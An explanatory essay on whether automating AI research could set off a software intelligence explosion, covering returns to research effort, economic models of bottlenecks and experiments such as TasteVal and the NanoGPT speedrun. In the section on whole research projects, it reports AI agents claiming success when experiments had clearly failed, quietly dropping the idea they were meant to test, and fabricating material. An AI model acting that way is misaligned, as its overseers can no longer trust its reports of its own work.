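Algorithms may have contributed more to AI progress than bigger training runs did, but people needed a rapidly growing stock of chips to discover them. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies use most of their chips to look for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

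### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly figure is also accurate only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that it does not. They estimated, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models. Over seven years, those rates compound to gains of 17-fold and 600-fold.

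For example, a new training method might halve the cost of training a small model but cut the cost of training a very large one by 90%. A company that adopts the method and then builds larger and larger models will record rising efficiency for years, even if its researchers discover nothing else. Some of the gains that seem to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from applying old ideas to larger models as companies buy more chips.

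This is a serious problem for anyone who uses past gains to predict a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips. Training runs could no longer keep growing, so the gains that depended on their growth would stop. This dependence on scale also makes research harder to automate with little compute, because a test on a small model may miss an algorithm whose main benefit appears in large ones.

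### Returns to research effort

To interpret the rate at which algorithms improve, we also need to know how fast research effort grew. If efficiency triples in a year, it matters whether research effort grew by a tenth or tenfold. The returns to research effort are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. When efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, we can estimate the returns by dividing the first growth rate by the second. The threshold for runaway growth is a return of 1.

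Tadepalli compares the published estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho studied chess programs in 2024, while Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of software. Davidson and Tom Houlden used data on computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill covered vision and language models. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would mean if AI did all the research, the chips stayed fixed, and doubling the workforce always doubled the pace of research.

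| Estimate | Field | Returns | Range | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer than the last |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% less time |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% less time |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% less time |
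| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% less time |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 | Between the same time and 41% less |

The chess figure of 0.83 for returns corresponds to an exponent *p* of about 0.8 in the equation for self-improvement. Growth would slow down, as Felten expected, but intelligence would still grow much faster than linearly.

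The estimates fall on both sides of 1 mainly because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at similar rates, so a modest error in either rate can move their ratio across 1. The result can also depend on whether we measure research effort by people or chips. If efficiency triples every year, using the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 2.3-fold a year, gives returns of about 1.3. Using the growth of the total stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, gives about 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research effort triple each year, which puts the returns at exactly 1.

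The choice of efficiency estimate matters even more. If research effort triples every year, a 1.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency means returns of about 0.4, while a tenfold gain means about 2.1. Results from one field also may not apply to another. The table's highest central estimate is for language models, the systems most likely to do AI research. But Tadepalli's estimate, which also relies mainly on language models, is close to 1.

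If these returns persisted and the first doubling took 12 months, the tenth would take about three and a half years with returns of 0.83 and less than three weeks with returns of 1.89. Every current system takes far longer than that to train, so the time needed for each round of improvement would probably slow growth well before the tenth doubling.

All of these estimates come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, through larger experiments or algorithms that work best at large scale, the returns to research with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than those in the table.

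## Economic models fitted to AI data, and the bottlenecks they include

Returns to research effort above 1 would lead to a runaway if AI did all the research and nothing else limited it. At present AI does only part of the research, and both AI and human researchers need chips for their experiments. Economists have therefore built models that combine the returns with other measurements, such as how much a more capable AI system helps the researchers who use it.

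### A test with three factors

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once around the loop. A better algorithm makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the added effort leads to better algorithms. Each step has a strength, and the acceleration sustains itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1:

returns to research effort × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

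"Research effort" here combines people, AI systems and experiments into one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to 1, their own estimate, and the last factor to 6.5, the slope of a line that relates models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training computing power. With this slope, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points if it helps as much as doubling the computing power would.

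They had almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

1 × 0.154 × 6.5 ≈ 1

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points.

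At 9%, the three factors multiply to about 0.56. Each doubling of efficiency would then add 4.5 ECI points and increase research effort by 48%. With returns of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double again in the same time, so progress with fixed chips and staff would slow.

Feedback of this strength still speeds up progress while companies keep adding people and chips. Each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. Including the first, these improvements add up to about 2.3 times the original, so steady growth in outside inputs would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much growth in efficiency as it would without feedback.

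### How firm the 15% and the 9% are

The threshold depends heavily on the returns to research effort, and the published estimates of those returns range widely.

| Returns to research effort | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 60-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5-fold |
| 1.89 | 8% | 3.7-fold |

(The percentages are continuously compounded, so a gain of 15.4% multiplies research effort by about 1.17.)

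The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models. If that estimate is right, a true fourfold gain would mean the acceleration is already self-sustaining. If the returns are 0.6, AI would have to raise research effort 60-fold over the same 16 points.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures people's productivity, but research needs chips too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If research effort depends on labour to the same degree, making people four times as productive raises it only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point. The feedback would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam similarly estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times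 stronger.

However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If research effort rose only 1.2-fold over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level after all 16, the average would still be 9%. But the gain over the last eight points would be 15% per point, which is right at the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain, based on how research budgets are divided. An older study implies that a one-point rise in ECI is worth as much as 15 to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the budget spent running those AI researchers, which AI companies don't publish. If a one-point rise is worth 30% more researchers, that share would have to be just over half for the loop to sustain itself at returns of 1. If it is worth 15% more, even the whole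 budget would not quite be enough.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

Cunningham and colleagues represent all research effort as a single quantity, as in Jones's equation, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

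Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both to rise fast enough.

Suppose a laboratory's research requires writing code and choosing experiments, and AI can only write code. If coding becomes a thousand times cheaper, the laboratory soon has more code than it can use, but its staff still choose experiments at the old pace. Research therefore hardly speeds up, despite the large gain in efficiency.

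Now suppose that AI also learns to choose experiments but still needs as much computing power for each task. If the laboratory employs 1,000 people and its chips do as much work as another 1,000, its total research can't exceed the work of 2,000 people, however many tasks AI can do, because the chips must divide their time among those tasks. With a workforce of fixed size, growth fades as ideas get harder to find.

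Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and the lower one determines whether growth eventually runs away. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He uses the lengths of METR's own tasks to estimate how research work is spread between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and the next to 8%.

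Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the recent growth in time horizons to better software, so on a fixed stock of chips each doubling would take about 285 days instead of 131. The capability returns follow from this sum:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The numerator is the yearly rate at which the human-only share of work would shrink with chips held fixed. It is the product of the effect of a longer horizon (1.31), the software share (0.46) and the growth rate of the horizon (1.93). In the denominator, 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff, and 0.39 reflects how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Tadepalli's unrounded figure is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

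The fit behind this estimate uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Length may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. A researcher might need ten minutes to decide which of two experiments is worth running, yet that decision could be one of the last things AI learns to do well. If so, the human-only share would shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

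### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Both central estimates are above 1, so Tadepalli's model predicts an explosion if they are exactly right. To allow for error, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different plausible combination of inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
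| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produce an intelligence explosion when Tadepalli draws the inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different share, so the figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other unknown. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The rest of the uncertainty depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

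Tadepalli's estimate of that rate averages four sources that disagree by more than a factor of ten. The highest, based on the falling price of running open models, would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, would put them at about 0.1. They traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that all but a factor of 2.6 depended on the scale of training.

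Tadepalli gives this lowest estimate only a sixth of the weight. The estimate is probably too pessimistic even for a fixed stock of chips, because a new algorithm that works best at large scale would still help a company that already has enough chips for large training runs.

The model sets no limit on the chips available for experiments, which makes an intelligence explosion look easier. It could also make one look harder, because it treats superhuman research judgement only as higher efficiency and so leaves out an explosion driven by that judgement. People always keep some share of the tasks in the model, so it never reaches full automation.

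### When one input can replace another

A shortage of chips for experiments matters less if more careful thinking can make up for it. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

Taxis and drivers have an elasticity close to zero, because a hundred drivers with ten cars can only drive ten at a time. Gas and electric heating have a high elasticity, because either can keep a house warm. AI research probably falls between these cases. A good researcher can learn more from each experiment, but many ideas still have to be tested on chips.

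The table shows what happens if research depends equally on labour and experiments, and labour grows while the chips for experiments stay fixed.

| Elasticity | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

When the elasticity is below 1, extra labour can increase research only up to a limit. That limit may be high. At an elasticity of 0.8, research can become several times faster before the shortage of experiments stops the acceleration.

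Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, because AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do, which raises the limit on research. If only people could do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would multiply research about sixfold. If only people could do a tenth of them, the increase would be about 370-fold. AI can't remove a shortage of experiments in the same way, because experiments need chips, and learning to do more tasks doesn't produce them.

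### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They modeled what would happen if AI could fully replace human AI researchers but the stock of chips stayed the same. An elasticity above 1 would make an explosion possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. An elasticity below 1 would rule it out unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

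Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. If companies use much more computing per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, computing and labour can probably replace each other.

They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they used computing power as the input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and computing replace each other easily. When they instead used the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models, they estimated −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

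The answers conflict because computing became cheaper while experiments on leading models became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves and the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input if the price is measured per calculation, but if it is measured per experiment, companies spent more because they couldn't do without the experiments, even as these became more expensive.

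Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-scale experiments, which is the input they were trying to study. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

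The first estimate is also fragile. It stayed high when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data, but it fell to 0.89, below the threshold in their model, when they calculated computing prices differently. They still describe the results as qualitatively similar.

How much the supply of chips limits AI research depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were accurate enough, the chips for one full-scale experiment could run a thousand tests. A one-off gain like this would speed up research, but the supply of chips would still limit it. To keep escaping that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

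The finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale suggests that this will be hard. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more and more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do now. More progress would then be possible on a fixed stock of chips than past progress suggests.

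### Data, and work that has to happen in order

Training data could be another bottleneck, but Cunningham and colleagues' calculation and Tadepalli's both leave it out. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of those gains can happen only once. Ho and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024, arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data.

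AI can also produce new data where answers are easy to check, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that it can practise in virtual environments. In fields where answers are hard to check, AI may need new methods that learn from far fewer examples. Much of AI research is programming and experiments with measurable results, so a data shortage might do less to prevent an intelligence explosion than to limit what it achieves in other fields.

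Running more AI researchers in parallel may also speed up progress only to a point. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models leave out this limit. The models account for duplicated effort, but in them enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they have to design, install and test each improvement before starting the next.

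Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. The outcome depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models still apply.
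- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only enough for exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

If Trammell is right, returns above 1 are necessary for a software intelligence explosion but not sufficient. The limit may still be high, since AI researchers can share code and experimental results without years of training. But copies of the same system tend to share the same biases, so they may all overlook the same idea.

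AI may also speed up only part of the work, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad had in mind. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the part AI does not speed up accounts for nearly all the cost.

### Loops through chips and investment

The models discussed so far keep the supply of chips fixed. In practice, better AI can bring in more money to buy chips and can help engineers design better ones. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one industry can also raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

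Two feedback loops can together make the percentage growth rate rise, even if neither could alone. Suppose that making software 10% better raises monthly progress in software by 7% and in chips by 4%, and that making chips 10% better raises monthly progress in chips by 7% and in software by 4%. If only software improves by 10%, its monthly progress rises by just 7%, so its percentage growth rate falls. But if both improve by 10%, monthly progress in each rises by about 11%, so the percentage growth rate of each rises slightly.

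Past technologies had similar feedback loops. For example, better chips run better chip-design software, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. AI would differ in how much of the research it could do itself. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other industries. Their model reached a finite-time singularity within six years. The result held with bottlenecks included, as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

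The simulation describes a hypothetical economy in which software research is already fully automated at the start. But it shows that returns below 1 in software alone would not rule out an explosion. Forethought also considers the wider loops stronger, giving software about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements and do not come from a fitted model.

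The wider loops are also slower, since companies have to raise money, build factories and find enough electricity. Cunningham and colleagues add that the link from AI to the economy has been weak so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' own revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they pay for most of their chips with investors' money. Investment can therefore exceed what AI earns, and it can also fall if investors become less optimistic.

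### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions partly because they describe different situations.

| Model | Who does the research | What can grow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | People with help from AI | AI capability, on fixed chips and staff | Feedback has about 56% of the strength it needs |
| Tadepalli | AI does a growing share of the tasks | Efficiency and capability, on fixed chips and staff | An explosion in 49% of simulations |
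| Whitfill and Wu | AI can fully replace people | Algorithms only | An explosion is possible at an elasticity of 2.58 but implausible at −0.10 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Software, other technologies and investment | A finite-time singularity within six years |

The results of Cunningham and colleagues and of Tadepalli are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of feedback since early 2025, when AI was mostly an assistant. Tadepalli describes where past trends would eventually lead if they continued, with AI doing nearly all the tasks. Feedback could therefore be too weak for runaway growth now and still become strong enough later.

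Other differences come from what the economists count as research. Counting experimental computing as well as staff would lower Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, which is too low for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't settle whether experimental computing should count.

AI companies could help answer the question without publishing their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers helped very little but doubling both helped a lot, experiments would be the bottleneck. A more reliable but more expensive test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. AI systems could provide the extra labour at a lower cost than people.

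## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Economic models require an estimate of how much AI helps with research, which is usually inferred from budgets, surveys or benchmark trends. Researchers can measure it more directly by giving people and AI systems the same work. The results depend heavily on the kind of work. The best AI systems now choose experiments more efficiently than experts when a computer can score the outcome, but slightly older systems did badly when they had to judge for themselves whether they had answered a research question.

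### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known early trial, which METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

That result is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new participants took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown.

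By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work that AI helps with most. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger. In a May 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported gain was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. The first trial had shown that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

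### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from programming them. An AI model reads a research problem and describes an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model then chooses the next experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours on a single AI chip or five days have passed.

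The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn left out of the test, the researcher has to choose which tenth of a large collection of web pages in nine languages is best for training a small language model.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for comparison, all of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding system and limits, and the best attempt served as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

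The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Efficiency can rise faster than quality because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out. If an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the rest, a model that reaches the same final score in 20 hours counts as twice as efficient. Yet its score is only about 5% higher than the expert's was at 20 hours.

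Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most used or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a new one. The experts' submissions contained no new methods either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new method, so the test can't show whether AI is worse at this than people.

The clear scoring probably helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see the scoring method, so the lower figure probably understates how well the model would compare with experts who couldn't see it.

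When Cunningham and colleagues calculated the threshold, a rise of about 15% in research effort per ECI point, they left out the benefit of choosing experiments better. On TasteVal, that benefit has recently been equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing per ECI point.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI did all the research, the acceleration would be self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the quality of AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the acceleration would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range. It wouldn't be self-sustaining at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that skill on small, quickly scored tasks carries over to the largest models.

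*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined part of the skill of choosing a problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. In it, AI models compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The choices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. But the researchers' preferences may be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better.

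### Improving what people have already optimised

AI companies need to improve algorithms that skilled people have already worked on for years. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

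METR defined an AI system's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the AI would achieve the same improvement, with the AI achieving more on smaller budgets and people achieving more on larger ones. METR calculated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI system's estimates of the effort behind each record.

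METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. Each speedup was equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some of the remaining changes because they worked only for the contest's exact target. METR had found a similar problem in ordinary programming, where project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

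The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments. A cheaper setup would have lowered the cost of the AI's improvements but probably wouldn't have made them much larger.

The study's results for human contestants give some support to people who expect an intelligence explosion. As contestants cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, the cost of each 1% improvement hardly changed. In Jones's equation, β was close to 0, meaning ideas got no harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, when people could still borrow known methods from elsewhere, a 1% improvement had cost only about $200.

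### The apple-picking model

If an AI system can match $3,300 of human work, running it ten times might seem to replace $33,000 of human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it might not. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

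Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *h* is the amount of picking people have done and *a* is the amount the robot has done. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. More robot work shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to an algorithm and AI can find 30 of them. Each $1,000 of AI work finds half of what remains of those 30, while each $1,000 of human work finds 5% of all remaining improvements.

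| Spending | AI alone finds | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| $3,000 | 26 | 14 |
| $7,000 | 30 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 64 |

The expenditure horizon here is about $7,000. Doubling the AI budget from that point adds almost nothing, whereas doubling the human budget raises the total from 30 to 51. A company would therefore use AI first and then return to paying people until a new model with a higher horizon came out. Progress would come in jumps instead of speeding up permanently, though frequent new models could make it look smooth.

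The jumps could still lead to self-sustaining acceleration, because in AI research the apples are improvements that make the next robot taller. If each 10 cm of extra reach gives access to enough apples to add 12 cm to the next robot, the gains grow with each generation. If it adds only 8 cm, the gains shrink, and an initial 10 cm leads to a total of 50 cm. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach, so a sparse patch there could stop the process even if there were plenty higher up.

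Several experiments fit the model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for two days on code for training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy didn't consider the changes novel research. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI on machine-learning research, found that extra computing power soon stopped improving the AI systems' results, which levelled off below the best human solution on the harder tasks.

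The NanoGPT results fit the model only partly. As the model predicts, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fell behind people as spending rose. But they were still finding small gains after several thousand dollars, and each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount of improvement.

In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the experts when the chip time ran out. This seems to contradict the model, but the model also predicts that AI leads at first. TasteVal's tasks were also new, so nobody had yet found the easy improvements, whereas NanoGPT contestants had been finding them for almost two years. A much longer version of TasteVal could show whether people eventually overtake AI.

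Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model leaves out an important effect. A human discovery often creates new easy improvements. For example, a new type of network comes with dozens of settings that AI can tune, so AI may have more to do than a fixed tree suggests.

### Whole research projects

A complete research project does not come with a preset score to improve. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to automate four such projects, from idea to finished paper, using AI agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models. Three of the projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

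The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. In one project, they had to combine two complicated methods. When training stopped after 1% of its steps, the coding agent switched to a simpler standard method and so dropped the idea it was supposed to test. In another, agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless. Agents also reported success when experiments had clearly failed.

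Four attempts are too few to show how common these failures are, and Trehan and Chopra had no human comparison group. People also helped to choose the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and edited the paper. The models are now old, and one of them, Opus 4.1, also achieved nothing on NanoGPT.

Newer models have had similar problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

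The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. The human authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have judged them more harshly as a result.

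A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), examined 800 research attempts by eight AI systems on 100 tasks in seven fields. It identified 45 kinds of failure, and the main ones occurred in all eight systems. Some systems fabricated material much more often than others, so some of the failures may be fairly easy to reduce.

Opus 4.8 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the kinds of work without changing the model.

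| Experiment | Work | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments to raise a known score | 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts |
| NanoGPT | Improve an algorithm that people have already optimised | About 1.5% faster |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Two rejected papers |

The same model performed close to expert level when it had a clear target, but far below that level when it didn't. Opus 5.5 is better at choosing experiments, but that alone doesn't show that it could produce an acceptable paper.

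### Whether the gains compound

In all these experiments, the AI doing the research stays the same. Opus 4.8 didn't become a better researcher by making NanoGPT faster, so its 1.5% gain doesn't show whether later gains would grow or shrink. TasteVal covers many generations of models, but companies added chips and staff throughout, so its trend can't show what would happen if both stayed fixed.

A few projects have AI systems improve AI systems on a small scale. One, listed by Kirgis and colleagues, is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the versions that do well on programming benchmarks are kept. But parts of the search process stay the same, so the system can't improve everything that limits it. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a fixed budget for generating data, training new models and testing them. By changing only the budget, researchers can measure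 how much the results depend on resources.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI had argued for more experiments in 2025. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, they pointed out that their own estimates of the returns to research effort depended on weak data. If a shortage of computing for experiments holds back research about as much as company budgets suggest, those returns fall by two-thirds, and all of their central estimates drop below the threshold of 1. They proposed three kinds of experiment:

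- Vary algorithms and training data separately, to measure how much software progress comes from better data.
- Randomly give researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

They didn't expect the experiments to settle the matter. The third kind, for example, would eventually need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few organisations can afford.

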